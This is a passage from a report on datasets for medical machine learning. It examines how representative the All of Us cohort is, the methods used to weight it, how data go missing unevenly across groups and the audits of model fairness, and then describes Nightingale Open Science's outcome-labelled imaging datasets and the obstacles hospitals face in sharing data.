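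In early December, Congress had still not settled the budget for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved a health spending bill by 34 votes to 28, and the committee's Democrats say it contains no direct Cures Act funding. The Senate committee published its version in November (KFF, *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations*, 2026). Neither bill is law. Federal agencies are running on a stopgap measure that expires on 11 December (Stand Up for Science Foundation, *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*).

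The cuts have already reduced enrolment and data collection. The programme planned to reach one million participants by the end of 2026. It had enrolled about 883,000 by June, and its funding page now lists 888,000, so it will almost certainly miss the target. It is concentrating instead on keeping the participants it has. One of its goals for 2026 was to have more than 300,000 people actively engaged, about a third of those enrolled.

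Lower enrolment also makes the gaps in the cohort harder to close. Borza's method directs new recruits to the right places, so it can do little when there are few recruits. The programme no longer has the money for new recruiting sites in areas with large Asian populations.

Mapes and colleagues counted everyone under 18 as underrepresented, and models trained on adults can fail on children's scans. But in May 2026 All of Us was enrolling children only up to the age of six, and the programme says the cuts have delayed its plans for a large group of children. NIH is preparing to put data from ECHO, a separate study that follows children from before birth, on the Researcher Workbench, though researchers will not at first be able to analyse the two collections together.

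## All of Us as training data: weights, gaps and small subgroups

A model trained on All of Us learns from people who chose to join, not from a random sample of Americans. Kambara, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Representativeness in the All of Us Cohort Using Inverse Probability Weighting*, compared 310,533 participants with 16,639 people from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), in which government staff interview and examine a random sample of residents. They confirmed that All of Us participants are older, better educated, more often female and less often white than the public, and found that participants are also more often insured and report worse health.

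UK Biobank's volunteers were healthier than other people of their age, while All of Us participants are sicker than the general public, probably in part because of recruitment through hospitals and clinics, where people are more likely to be ill. Without a correction, a model trained on UK Biobank will tend to predict too little disease in the general public, and one trained on All of Us will tend to predict too much.

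### Weighting the volunteers

Kambara and colleagues corrected for this with inverse probability weights, as van Alten's team did for UK Biobank. They pooled the two groups and built a statistical model to estimate p, the probability that a person with a given set of traits came from All of Us and not from NHANES. It used ten traits: age, sex, race and ethnicity, birthplace, education, marital status, insurance, smoking, drinking and self-rated health. Each participant's weight is then

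weight = (1 − p) / p

A retired, well-insured woman with a degree might have a p of 0.8, which gives her a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A young man without insurance might have a p of 0.1 and a weight of 0.9/0.1, or 9, so he counts as much as 36 people like her. The team then rescaled the weights so that the totals for each combination of age, sex, and race and ethnicity matched the US population.

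Extreme weights are costly because a few people come to dominate the result. A common formula for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision, is

effective size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose 900 people have a weight of 0.25 and 100 have a weight of 9. The weights add up to 1,125 and their squares to 8,156, so the effective sample size is about 155. The 100 people with large weights supply 80% of the total weight, and one unusual person among them can shift an average noticeably.

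To test the weights, Kambara and colleagues measured how strongly pairs of traits, such as very good health and drinking at least twice a week, go together in All of Us and in NHANES. The R² between the two sets of results, which would be 1 if one predicted the other perfectly, was 0.74 without the weights and 0.96 with them.

That is a large improvement, but the team checked the weights only on the ten traits used to build them. The UK Biobank weights that van Alten and colleagues built removed less of the bias for traits left out of the weighting, and the same is likely true of the All of Us weights. The All of Us weights also cover only the 75% of participants who had answered every question. NHANES also has a volunteer problem, since the share of people who agreed to an interview fell from 51.0% before the pandemic to 34.6% after it.

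### Two less encouraging results

Wang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Weighting the United States All of Us Research Program data*, used a simpler method called raking. It adjusts participants' weights to match national figures for one trait, then the next, and repeats the cycle until all the traits match at once. Raking needs only published national percentages, which suits a platform that does not allow individual records to be exported. The team weighted 100,391 participants with complete data to match the 2020 National Health Interview Survey (NHIS), another government survey, on age, sex, race and ethnicity, region, income and home ownership.

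| | National survey | All of Us | All of Us, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 31.2% | 32.2% | 29.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 4.7% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Diabetes | 9.3% | 11.7% | 11.0% |
| Has ever smoked | 16.1% | 35.1% | 30.1% |
| Has health insurance | 88.9% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| College graduate | 29.8% | 66.7% | 65.6% |

Weighting shrank the average gap between All of Us and the national survey by 52% for demographic traits but by only 19% for health measures. Smoking accounted for about 70% of the improvement in health measures, but the national figure of 16.1% is oddly low for people who have ever smoked, so the two surveys may have measured smoking differently. Weighting moved the estimates for high blood pressure and heart disease further from the national figures. It did not match on education, and the weighted cohort still had more than twice the national share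 of college graduates.

In *To weight or not to weight* (2024), Salvatore, Kundu and colleagues compared weights for All of Us, UK Biobank and a University of Michigan biobank that had recruited mostly surgical patients. Weighting lowered the estimated frequency of a typical diagnosis by 18% in All of Us and 39% in the Michigan biobank, and raised it by 6% in UK Biobank. These directions are as expected, because participants in All of Us and the Michigan biobank were rather sick and those in UK Biobank were rather healthy.

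The weights worked less well at reproducing a known sex difference in colorectal cancer. In national figures from the United States and Britain, women's odds of the disease are about 24% to 34% lower than men's. The UK Biobank estimate was about 32% with or without weighting, and weighting moved Michigan's estimate from 15% to 20%, closer to the national figures. In All of Us, weighting lowered the estimate from 9% to 5%, with an interval that included no difference. Salvatore and colleagues also searched the records for other diagnoses linked to colorectal cancer. In All of Us, weighting cut the number of statistically significant links from 25 to 5, all of which had been among the strongest before weighting. Part of the problem may be that they left disability out of the All of Us weights, because about 61% of participants had no usable answer.

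### When weights help a prediction model

None of these three studies trained a prediction model on weighted data, but their results and some arithmetic suggest when doing so would be worthwhile.

If people with the same age, blood pressure and smoking history face the same risk whether or not they joined the cohort, a flexible model with enough data can learn the right risks from participants alone, and weights would only add noise. Weights help when something that isn't among the model's inputs affects both who joins and who falls ill. Suppose 30% of participants are in poor health, against 15% of the public, and the yearly risk of a hospital stay is 20% for people in poor health and 5% for everyone else. A model without general health as an input will learn an average risk of 9.5%, but the public's average is 7.25%. Weights based on self-rated health would correct this, and so would adding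 self-rated health as an input.

Weights are also useful for testing. A developer needs a sample that resembles the country to estimate how many Americans a model would flag or how often it would be right nationwide.

National weights do much less for the problem that All of Us was designed to solve. Because All of Us recruited Black people at nearly twice their share of the population, the weights would make each Black participant count, on average, for a little over half a person. The weighted data would represent the population better but cover Black patients less well. A developer who wants a model that works well for Black patients should usually train on the cohort as recruited and keep the weights for estimating national performance. Kambara and colleagues similarly offer their weights as an option, not as a sign that All of Us ought to match the population.

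Nor can national weights prepare a model for a clinic whose patients look nothing like the national average.

### Who drops out when data are missing

Tang and colleagues report that 425,831 (57%) of the 747,028 people in the June 2026 release have survey answers, physical measurements, health records and genetic data. Only 43,374 (6%) also have Fitbit data. A developer who wants complete records therefore has to exclude at least two in five participants, and those excluded are not a random sample.

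Kunnath, Sack and Wilkins (2024), in *Relative predictive value of sociodemographic factors for chronic diseases*, found that 141,878 of the 372,050 participants in an earlier All of Us release had filled in the optional survey about their own medical history.

| | All participants | Gave a medical history |
|---|---|---|
| White | 54.0% | 71.5% |
| Black | 19.9% | 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 16.7% | 9.4% |
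| Income under $10,000 | 14.2% | 5.8% |
| On Medicaid | 17.9% | 8.4% |
| Degree beyond a bachelor's | 20.9% | 32.0% |

About half of the white participants had given a medical history, compared with one in six of the Black participants. Any analysis that needs this survey therefore loses most of the extra diversity that recruiters achieved. The raking study shows the same loss. Its 100,391 people with complete data were 77.9% non-Hispanic white, compared with 63.6% nationally, although the full cohort is known for having a smaller share of white people than the country. Kunnath and colleagues used weights to make their smaller group resemble the full cohort, which brought the Black share back to 20.4%, but those figures still came from 12,472 people.

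Tang and colleagues compared the people who had each type of data with the whole cohort and found that their make-up differed by less than 10%, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. If that means percentage points, it is a weak test for small groups. Asian participants make up 3.4% of those with genomes, so they could be missing entirely from a type of data and the difference would still be under the threshold.

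### Uneven health records

Some health records come from the recruiting health systems, and others come from participants through three online channels. Nearly 59,000 participants used the most popular channel. When a participant's records arrive by both routes, the programme releases only the health system's version to avoid duplicates, so visits that appear only in the participant's version are left out. Tang and colleagues warn that records from either route may be incomplete.

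Health systems may also record weight in different units, some in pounds and others in kilograms, so researchers have to convert them. A man 1.75 metres tall who weighs 154 pounds has a body mass index of about 23, but a program that reads the 154 as kilograms will calculate an index of 50. Tang and colleagues found few wildly wrong heights and weights, so researchers mostly need to convert the units carefully.

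All of Us gets its death data from health records and programme staff, who record deaths they hear about, whereas UK Biobank follows its members through national records. A model trained to predict death in All of Us may therefore count some people as survivors because no participating hospital or staff member knew they had died.

Missing diagnoses do similar damage. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (2024) compared the conditions that 134,513 participants reported with those in their health records. Records were more reliable for people with better access to care, and models that predict disease also worked better for them. Suppose 20% of people in each of two groups have diabetes, but the records capture 90% of cases in the group with good access to care and 60% in the group with worse access. A model trained on these records will learn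 rates of 18% and 12% and wrongly rate the second group as healthier. The records alone would not reveal this error. All of Us is unusual in also having self-reported conditions to check them against, for participants who provided them.

The data types in Tang's report include no scans or photographs, so All of Us cannot replace the X-ray and skin collections. Specialist measurements can also be nearly absent. In an early version of the data, 6,665 participants had a diagnosis of glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve and often involves high pressure in the eye, but fewer than 20 had an eye pressure recorded in the standard field.

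The June 2026 release adds doctors' notes for 99,838 people, about a fifth of those with health records. Doctors often write in free text what the coded fields leave out, so the notes may contain some of these missing measurements. But limiting a study to people who have them shrinks the cohort again, and some health systems may not have supplied notes.

### The Fairlogue audit

A cohort this large and diverse should at least let researchers check whether a model works for everyone. Souligne and Subbian (2026) tried this in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue*, on two published models that other teams had built with All of Us data. They used Fairlogue, their free software for comparing a model's errors between groups, including groups defined by both race and gender.

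The first model predicts bleeding within 90 days in people taking SSRIs, a common class of antidepressant that can cause bleeding. It uses 88 facts about each patient, such as other illnesses and medicines. Souligne and Subbian rebuilt it for each of four drugs and for all four together, using random forests and LightGBM, two standard methods that combine many decision trees. The combined group had 12,850 people, of whom 667 (5.2%) bled.

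This group was much less diverse than All of Us as a whole. It was 81.6% white, 16.9% Black and 1.4% Asian. Those shares account for everyone, so people of any other race must have been left out. Only 1.3% were Hispanic, compared with about a fifth of the full cohort, probably because the analysis required a standard answer on race, which most Hispanic participants had not given.

The random forests ranked patients better (AUROC 0.751 to 0.818, against 0.556 to 0.798 for LightGBM), but the two methods had similar fairness results. The share of patients flagged and the share of false alarms differed little between groups, mainly because the models flagged very few people. Sensitivity differed much more, and most between groups defined by both race and gender.

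The second model predicts stroke within two years in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Its original developers had already tried to make it fair by tuning it to reduce differences in AUROC between groups and giving each group its own cut-off. They also trained it on 8,777 people from six states with a low share of Black patients (9.2% of the training group) and tested it on 2,383 people from five states with a higher share (28.5%). Strokes were about twice as common in the test states (14.8% against 7.1%). Everyone in the study was white or Black.

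The rebuilt model had an AUROC of 0.759 and an accuracy of 81.7%. Predicting no stroke for everyone would have been more accurate. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the groups with the highest and lowest figures.

| Stroke model | By race | By gender | By race and gender together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged as high-risk | 13.1 | 1.5 | 13.8 |
| Share of healthy people wrongly flagged | 10.1 | 1.3 | 10.3 |
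| Sensitivity | 1.8 | 3.2 | 9.4 |

Souligne and Subbian take the larger gaps for combined groups as evidence that checks by race or gender alone miss part of the problem. Such checks can miss large gaps. For example, a model might catch 60% of strokes in Black women, 80% in Black men, 78% in white women and 62% in white men. With equal numbers of strokes in each group, its sensitivity would be 70% for both races, 69% for women and 71% for men. These figures are nearly equal, even though sensitivity is 20 points lower for Black women than for Black men.

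But the gap between groups defined by both race and gender must be at least as large as the gap by race or by gender alone, even for a fair model. The figure for all Black patients is an average of the figures for Black women and Black men, so one of the two must be at least as high and the other at least as low. Smaller groups also have noisier figures, which widens the gap further.

To allow for this, Fairlogue assigns patients to groups at random, recalculates the error rates and compares the real gaps with the gaps between the random groups. For the stroke model, the real gaps were about as large as the random ones. For the bleeding model, the intervals around the groups' error rates overlapped heavily, and no group did worse consistently across the drugs. Souligne and Subbian conclude that most of the gaps were no larger than random grouping would give.

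That conclusion is firmer for strokes than for bleeding. The software also calculates an "unfairness value", which the team considered acceptable up to 0.10. For the bleeding model's negative predictions (patients it did not flag), the average value ranged from 0.14 to 0.315. Souligne and Subbian suggest that other illnesses, medicines or social conditions may explain the remaining differences. Their comparison gives little support for that, because a gap no larger than random grouping produces needs no such explanation. It also can't show that the models are fair, because the groups were too small to reveal any but very large differences.

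### Ten events

The bleeding study included only 183 Asian patients. At the overall rate of 5.2%, about 10 of them would have bled. If the model caught 7 of those 10, its sensitivity would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 93%. The model's true miss rate could then plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65% of bleeds.

Splitting the group by gender makes this worse. About 27% of the patients were men, so the group would include about 49 Asian men, with two or three bleeds among them. With three bleeds, the measured sensitivity can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The 43 Asian patients taking citalopram, one of the four drugs, probably had about two bleeds.

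Measuring a sensitivity of 70% to within 10 points either way takes about 81 bleeds, or about 1,550 Asian patients. With the same mix of people, the study would have needed around 109,000 participants to include that many. All of Us has more than 20,000 Asian participants, so the shortage arises largely because the analysis keeps only those with health records, a prescription for one of four drugs and the required answers. Recruiting more Asian people would help, but so would studying a question that applies to more of those already enrolled.

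### Models that moved in and out

In external validation, All of Us has served both as the test and as the source of the model.

Baxter, Saseendrakumar and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Analytics for Glaucoma Using Data From the All of Us*, began with a model from their own hospital at the University of California San Diego. It used 15 variables from the general health record, and no eye examination data, to predict which glaucoma patients would need surgery or laser treatment within six months. Its AUROC was 0.67 in San Diego but 0.49, no better than guessing, on 1,231 All of Us participants from 26 recruiting sites. Its accuracy still rose from 62% to 69%, because surgery was rarer in All of Us (23.2% of patients against 45.2%) and predictions of no surgery were therefore right more often.

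The two groups of patients differed in many ways. A third of the All of Us patients were Black, more than five times the share in San Diego, while 12.7% of the San Diego patients were Asian, compared with 2.2% in All of Us. The original model was also trained on less than a third as many patients as the All of Us group had. The test cannot separate the effects of these differences.

The team then trained new models on All of Us, using 56 facts about each patient. The AUROC was 0.80 for logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and 0.99 for a random forest. A score of 0.99 for predicting eye surgery without any information about the eye is hard to believe. The team correctly deleted everything recorded after the operation for patients who had surgery, but kept the other patients' full records. The number of days of contact with the health system was among the random forest's most important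 predictors, and it may have partly indicated which records had been cut short. Baxter and colleagues did not test the new models outside All of Us.

A Stanford team has since taken a glaucoma model in the other direction, from All of Us to its own patients. In *Validating a Deep Learning Algorithm to Identify Patients with Glaucoma*, Xiang, Ravindranath and Wang (2026) started with a model trained on All of Us to identify glaucoma from general health records, continued its training on some Stanford patients and tested it on others. The full Stanford group had 20,636 patients, 15% of them with glaucoma. The best version had an AUROC of 0.883, and of the 10% of patients it rated most at risk, 65.7% had glaucoma. This is promising for a cheap first check, but because of the extra training, it doesn't show how well the All of Us model would do at Stanford without it. Performance improved as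 the team retrained more of the network and used more data, which suggests that the local records mattered a good deal.

The largest test applied a model trained on British data to Americans. Steinfeldt, Wild and colleagues (2025), in *Medical history predicts phenome-wide disease onset*, trained a network on the health records of 502,489 UK Biobank members to estimate their risk of 1,741 diseases. They then ran it, unchanged, on 259,234 people in All of Us, 45% of them not white. They measured performance by the C-index, which is like the AUROC but accounts for when people fall ill.

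In UK Biobank, adding the network's estimates improved on predictions from age and sex alone for most diseases. Of the 1,414 improvements the team could check in All of Us, 1,115 (78.9%) replicated. Performance was similar across the groups that All of Us counts as underrepresented. For 78 diseases (5.5%), including osteoporosis and a common skin cancer, adding the network's estimates made predictions in All of Us worse than using age and sex alone.

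This is much better than the glaucoma result, partly because the network had learned from half a million people and 14,444 kinds of record entry, and had to beat only a very simple baseline. The C-index also measures only whether the model ranks people in the right order. Steinfeldt and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on healthy volunteers may underestimate absolute risks, so a hospital would have to recalibrate it. And when poor access to care has kept a diagnosis out of someone's record, the test counts a prediction of health as correct even though the person has the disease.

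The question of who is in the sample also applies to Fitbit data. *The All of Us Research Program's wearables dataset* covers 59,018 people, 82% of whom also answered a survey about their neighbourhoods, social lives and stress. It urges users to plan comparisons between groups carefully.

*A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) trained a diffusion model on All of Us Fitbit records to simulate people's hourly step counts, then tested it on participants in HeartSteps, a study of phone prompts to walk more. The simulated people walked substantially less on average than the real ones. Between two points in training, the model's fit to the All of Us participants improved while its fit to the HeartSteps participants worsened, so the extra training had taught it patterns specific to the All of Us cohort.

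### What outsiders can check

Researchers can move models into and out of the Researcher Workbench, but they cannot take participants' records out. Registered users can rerun published analyses inside it. Baxter and colleagues shared their code there, and Kambara and colleagues shared their weights. A hospital may be unable to compare its own patients with All of Us participants record by record, because it cannot download the participants' records and its own privacy rules may stop it from uploading its patients' records.

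Publishing the results is harder still, because the All of Us Research Program's *Data and Statistics Dissemination Policy* forbids researchers to publish any count of 1 to 20 participants, or any figure, including a percentage, that would let a reader work out such a count. The rule protects people in small groups, who are the easiest to identify, and is stricter than the limit of ten that applied to the Epic Cosmos diabetes study. But it hides the numbers most needed for checking subgroups. The figure of about ten Asian patients who bled is an estimate from the overall rate, because researchers could not publish the true count.

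The rule can also affect large groups. If 500 people in a group have a disease and a model catches 97% of them, readers can calculate that it misses 15. Under a strict reading, the policy rules out publishing both the 500 and the 97%. Researchers can round the figures, merge groups or leave cells blank, but each makes it harder for readers to tell whether a model fails a particular group. They can also ask the programme for an exception, but the policy says exceptions will be rare.

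## Nightingale: images from several health systems, labelled with what happened to the patient

All of Us offers researchers no X-rays or biopsy slides, and its health records often omit what later happened to participants. Nightingale Open Science, a much smaller non-profit platform, hosts medical images linked to what happened to the patient. Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist then at the University of Chicago, and Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in December 2021 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The main funders were the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, the investor Ken Griffin and Schmidt Futures, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisation. Tech Brew's *A 40-terabyte dataset could make AI more useful to doctors* puts the starting budget at $6 million, about a ninetieth of what All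 of Us received in 2023.

Nightingale's founders had noticed that fields such as translation and image recognition advanced quickly once everybody could work on the same data and compete on the same task. They wanted similar datasets for medicine, open to any researcher at little cost and built around an unsolved problem.

To get access, a researcher had to prove their identity, show they knew how to handle sensitive data and sign an agreement limiting them to non-profit research. The project itself did not need approval, which can take months elsewhere. Researchers work on Nightingale's own cloud platform and, as with All of Us, cannot download the data. Company employees could join if their research was non-profit. According to Tech Brew, several hundred researchers signed up in the first months, and classes at Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began using the data.

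Hospitals supply the data without asking each patient. Obermeyer told Tech Brew that asking hundreds of thousands of people would be impossible, and that US privacy law does not require consent once the data are de-identified. Howard Chen, a radiology informatics specialist at the Cleveland Clinic who was not involved, worried that a large and detailed enough collection might let someone re-identify a patient, and asked whether patients should have a say. Like other hospital data collected without consent, Nightingale's data have no volunteer bias but cover only patients of the institutions that supply them.

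### Why the label matters as much as the headcount

Models trained on labels that record doctors' judgements, such as those in the chest X-ray collections, also learn the doctors' mistakes. Two studies by Nightingale's founders and their colleagues show how much the choice of label can matter for Black patients.

The first is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). Many American health systems used commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complicated illnesses. The software scored each patient by predicting how much their care would cost in the following year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital with the patients' illnesses.

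At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, an average of 4.8 against 3.8. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But a Black patient cost about $1,800 less a year than a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Suppose a Black patient is expected to cost $8,000 and an equally ill white patient $9,800, and the programme takes anyone above $9,000. It will take only the white patient, although both predictions are accurate. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that choosing patients by illness would have raised the share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

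Black patients made up about 12% of this group, close to their share of the US population, so they were not underrepresented. Adding more would have made the software predict their lower costs more precisely. When the team worked with the manufacturer to train a version with a label that combined cost and health, the excess of chronic illness among Black patients, compared with white patients who had the same score, fell by 84%.

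The second study, *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021), concerns knee arthritis. Black patients report more knee pain than white patients even when radiologists grade the damage on their X-rays as equal. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, from stress for example, or the grading scale may overlook damage that causes pain. Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network on knee X-rays from a public American study of about 4,200 people, using each patient's reported pain as the label instead of the radiologist's grade.

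The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the gap in pain between Black and white patients, and the network's predictions accounted for 43%. Results were similar for people with lower incomes or less education. The network's advantage came from the racial and economic diversity of its training data.

Networks can recognise race from X-rays, as CheXzero did with chest images, so the network could have explained part of the racial gap by predicting more pain for Black patients without finding anything wrong in the knee. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the network also predicted pain better than the grades did across all patients.

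A useful label has to measure what the model is meant to predict, and measure it equally well in every group. These studies don't show that outcome labels always do this better than judgement labels. Cost is an outcome, recorded without anyone's opinion of how ill the patient was, yet using it as the label produced the bias in the first study. In the second study, pain was the better label even though it is subjective.

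### The eight datasets

Nightingale launched with five datasets and has since added at least three. Each dataset's name contains a code for its source, such as "ntuh" for National Taiwan University Hospital. The sizes in the table come from *Nightingale*, Neuroanalytics' guide to the collection for researchers.

| Dataset | Source | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent heart attack | Contra Costa's county health system, California | 48,000 ECGs | Find heart attacks that nobody noticed |
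| High-risk breast cancer | Providence, a hospital chain mostly in the western United States | 175,000 biopsy slides | Identify dangerous cancers |
| Cardiac arrest | National Taiwan University Hospital | 24,106 ECGs | Sort cardiac arrests into types |
| Fractures and pain | Stanford, California | 64,000 chest X-rays | Predict broken bones and pain |
| Covid-19 | Providence | 7,500 chest X-rays | Decide which emergency patients need care first |
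| Emergency heart attack (added later) | Brigham and Women's Hospital, Boston | 104,000 ECGs | Assess the risk of heart attack |
| Tuberculosis (added later) | Wellgen Medical, a company that makes automated microscopes | 75,000 images of sputum smears | Detect active disease |
| Tamil Nadu (added later) | A field study in southern India | 4,500 participants | Combine several tests on each person |

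An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through sensors on the skin. It is cheap and takes a few minutes. A heart attack that the patient never noticed can leave part of the heart's wall moving abnormally, which an ultrasound scan can show. The silent heart attack dataset pairs ECGs with the results of such scans. *Linking Electrocardiogram and Echocardiogram* (Joshi, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these labels with those in older ECG collections, which come from doctors' readings of the ECG itself. Interpreting the ultrasound still takes judgement, but a model trained on these labels could learn to detect something in an ECG that a cardiologist would miss.

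The cardiac arrest dataset addresses sudden cardiac death, which kills about 350,000 Americans a year. In most cases doctors can't find a cause even afterwards. The fracture dataset uses chest X-rays, which show the ribs and spine as well as the lungs and so may reveal weakening bones. Matthew Lungren, who led that dataset, also worked on Stanford's CheXpert. Anyone who trains a model on one and tests it on the other should first check whether the same patients appear in both.

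A single research group can rarely produce labels like these. Many US health systems record a death only if it happens in their own hospital, and only about a third of American deaths occur in any hospital, so a system may miss two-thirds or more of its patients' deaths. Nightingale's staff therefore work inside the hospital's own system, matching patients to cancer registries and Social Security death records before removing names and other identifiers.

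Nightingale's breast cancer dataset shows what outcome labels add to tissue images. For *Publicly Available Datasets of Breast Histopathology H&E Whole-Slide Images*, Tafavvoghi, Bongo and colleagues (2023) searched for every public collection of whole scanned breast tissue slides stained with the standard two dyes. They found 17 collections with 10,385 slides, and only six included clinical data about the patients. One collection came from China and the rest from Europe and North America. The most popular was from the US project The Cancer Genome Atlas, which 52% of the studies they reviewed used. Only 14% of the studies tested a model on outside data. The review left out collections that, like Nightingale's, require a data use agreement.

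An early version of Nightingale's breast dataset had seven times as many slides as those 17 collections together, and better labels. Dossou, Gbenou and Nono (2023), in *Pretrained Vision Models for Predicting High-Risk Breast Cancer Stage*, report 72,400 slides from 4,335 biopsies, taken between 2014 and 2020 and linked to each patient's cancer stage and to whether she died. But the slides came from only 3,425 patients, about 21 slides each. The public collections had more patients: the numbers that Tafavvoghi and colleagues give for 14 of them add up to roughly 6,200, though some patients are counted twice.

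A cancer's stage records how far it had spread when doctors found it, which depends partly on the tumour and partly on how soon the woman had a mammogram. A slow-growing cancer in a woman without insurance may reach stage 3 before anyone finds it, while an aggressive one caught early may be stage 1. A model trained to predict stage therefore learns some mixture of biology and access to care. Death is a clearer label, though it also depends on how well doctors treated the patient.

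The tuberculosis label comes from the laboratory. A smaller public set from the same supplier, Wellgen Medical's *Detecting Mycobacterium tuberculosis Bacilli from TB Smear Images* (2024), contains images collected across Asia. Every positive image in it comes from a patient whose sputum grew the bacterium in culture, which is much stronger evidence than a technician's reading of a smear, but an image counts as positive only if the bacteria are visible. A model trained on that set can learn to find visible bacteria faster than a person, but it can't learn to recognise patients whose smears look clean and whose cultures later turn positive.

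### What hospitals found hard to share

Many of the hospitals that Nightingale approached declined, citing privacy or lack of money among other reasons. At some that agreed, legal teams still read the rules far more strictly than the law required. The founders attributed this to incentives, since a hospital lawyer is held responsible for a leak but gets no credit for a discovery, so refusing is safer. Offering standard agreements that other hospitals had already signed helped, because most legal teams did not want to go first. Working with a senior researcher or manager who had the authority to weigh the risk against the benefit to patients also helped.

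Technical obstacles surprised the founders more. More than once, they found that the company storing a hospital's images or ECGs was entitled by contract to charge a high fee for each image exported. The hospital hadn't noticed because it had never tried to export so many. At a hypothetical $1 per image, exporting the 64,000 X-rays in the fracture dataset would cost $64,000, more than a small hospital is likely to spend to help outside researchers.

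One top-ranked academic hospital recorded continuous heart and oxygen signals from patients in monitored beds. To save storage space, it began overwriting them 24 hours after each patient went home, although the cost of keeping them was negligible. Other hospitals did the same. This limits the datasets anyone can build, because a researcher who learns in March that a patient has died cannot recover the signals from a stay in January.

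*Health Data Platforms*, by Nightingale's founders, Mullainathan and Obermeyer, describes the same difficulties in their own research on heart attacks. They could use the hospital's records only because one of them was on its payroll. The other, who taught at the same university, had no access. Any analyst they wanted to hire had to become a hospital employee. The ECGs were stored as PDF pictures, so the team had to write software to turn the printed lines back into numbers. The project took more than eight years, though they admit that much of the delay was their own fault.

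They conclude that scarce data, more than money, regulation or reluctant doctors, explains why hospitals use so little AI. Both have a financial interest in that conclusion. They co-founded and hold equity in Dandelion Health, a for-profit company that leases access to de-identified records from large US health systems to developers of medical AI. They have also declared equity in LookDeep Health, a healthcare services company. They disclose the Dandelion stake in the paper, which describes the company at length. Obermeyer made the same argument in testimony to Congress, so that testimony is not independent support. The claim that scarce data is the main obstacle needs support from researchers without a financial interest in it.

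### Patients whom nobody tested

An outcome label exists only if somebody recorded the outcome, a problem statisticians call selective labelling. The missing blood tests in emergency patients were one case of it. A blocked heart artery likewise appears in the data only if a doctor ordered the test that finds it, so doctors' decisions shape outcome labels too.

Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients from each of two groups, and 100 patients in each group have a blocked artery. Doctors test 200 patients in the first group and find 60 of the blockages. They test only 50 in the second group and find 30.

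| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of blockage | 10% | 10% |
| Rate if untested patients count as healthy | 6% | 3% |
| Rate if the dataset leaves out untested patients | 30% | 60% |

If the developers treat untested patients as healthy, their model will learn that the second group has half the risk of the first, whereas if they drop untested patients, it will learn that the second group has twice the risk. The first estimate is too low and the second too high, even though every test result in the data is correct.

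*Health Data Platforms* shows how large this problem can be. The researchers trained a model on a large academic hospital's records to predict which emergency patients would turn out to have a blocked artery if tested. Among the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk, doctors had tested only 38.3%. Of the untested patients in that group, 15.6% had a serious heart problem within 30 days of the visit, so a dataset that marked the untested patients as healthy would be wrong about many of them.

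The researchers found a way partly round this. Some emergency department shifts test more patients than others, and patients don't choose a shift by how much it tests, so comparing shifts is close to running an experiment. The highest-risk patients were 2.5 percentage points less likely to die if they arrived on a shift that tested a lot, a 32% reduction. For patients as a whole, more testing made no measurable difference, because doctors also tested many people who didn't need it. The researchers estimate that hospitals willing to spend up to $150,000 per year of life gained should drop 62% of the tests.

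Following patients for 30 days reduces the problem, but a patient who has a heart attack and goes to a different hospital may still count as healthy. National death records catch only those who die. Nightingale's fracture data may likewise miss a broken hip that was set elsewhere, and its silent heart attack data may miss patients whom no doctor sent for an ultrasound.

Developers can add errors when they fill gaps in the data. Dossou and colleagues assigned stage 1, the most common stage, to every breast biopsy with no stage on file, which let them use every slide. But if women with missing stages had more advanced cancers on average, perhaps because they went elsewhere for treatment or stopped coming, the model learned to classify some advanced cancers as early. Leaving those biopsies out would have been safer, but the data would have been less complete.

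### How diverse is the collection?

*Nightingale Open Science*, a page from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, describes the data as diverse and says that the partners include under-resourced health systems "whose data aren't usually represented in machine learning." The county system in Contra Costa and the study in Tamil Nadu fit that description. Most of the other data come from the kinds of institutions that are usually represented. Three of Nightingale's five American datasets come from California and Massachusetts, the two states that most often supplied patients in the studies Kaushal and colleagues counted.

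The greater weakness is that each dataset comes from one source. The collection covers Californians, Taiwanese and Tamils, but researchers studying cardiac arrest have only the Taiwanese hospital, whose patients are presumably almost all East Asian, and those studying breast cancer have only Providence. The variety in the other datasets doesn't help them check whether their models work for a Black woman in Alabama or for anyone in Africa.

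Chicago Booth gives no figures to support the claim, and Neuroanalytics' guide gives the size of each dataset but no breakdown by race, age or income. AIM-AHEAD, a US programme that promotes health equity and a more diverse AI workforce, used part of the breast cancer data for a contest in 2023. Its announcement, *2023 Health Equity Data Challenge* (2023), lists Black, Asian, Hispanic, American Indian or Alaska Native, and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients, but not how many there were in each group. The contest data came from 842 patients, so a group that made up 3% of them would have about 25 people, split between training and testing.

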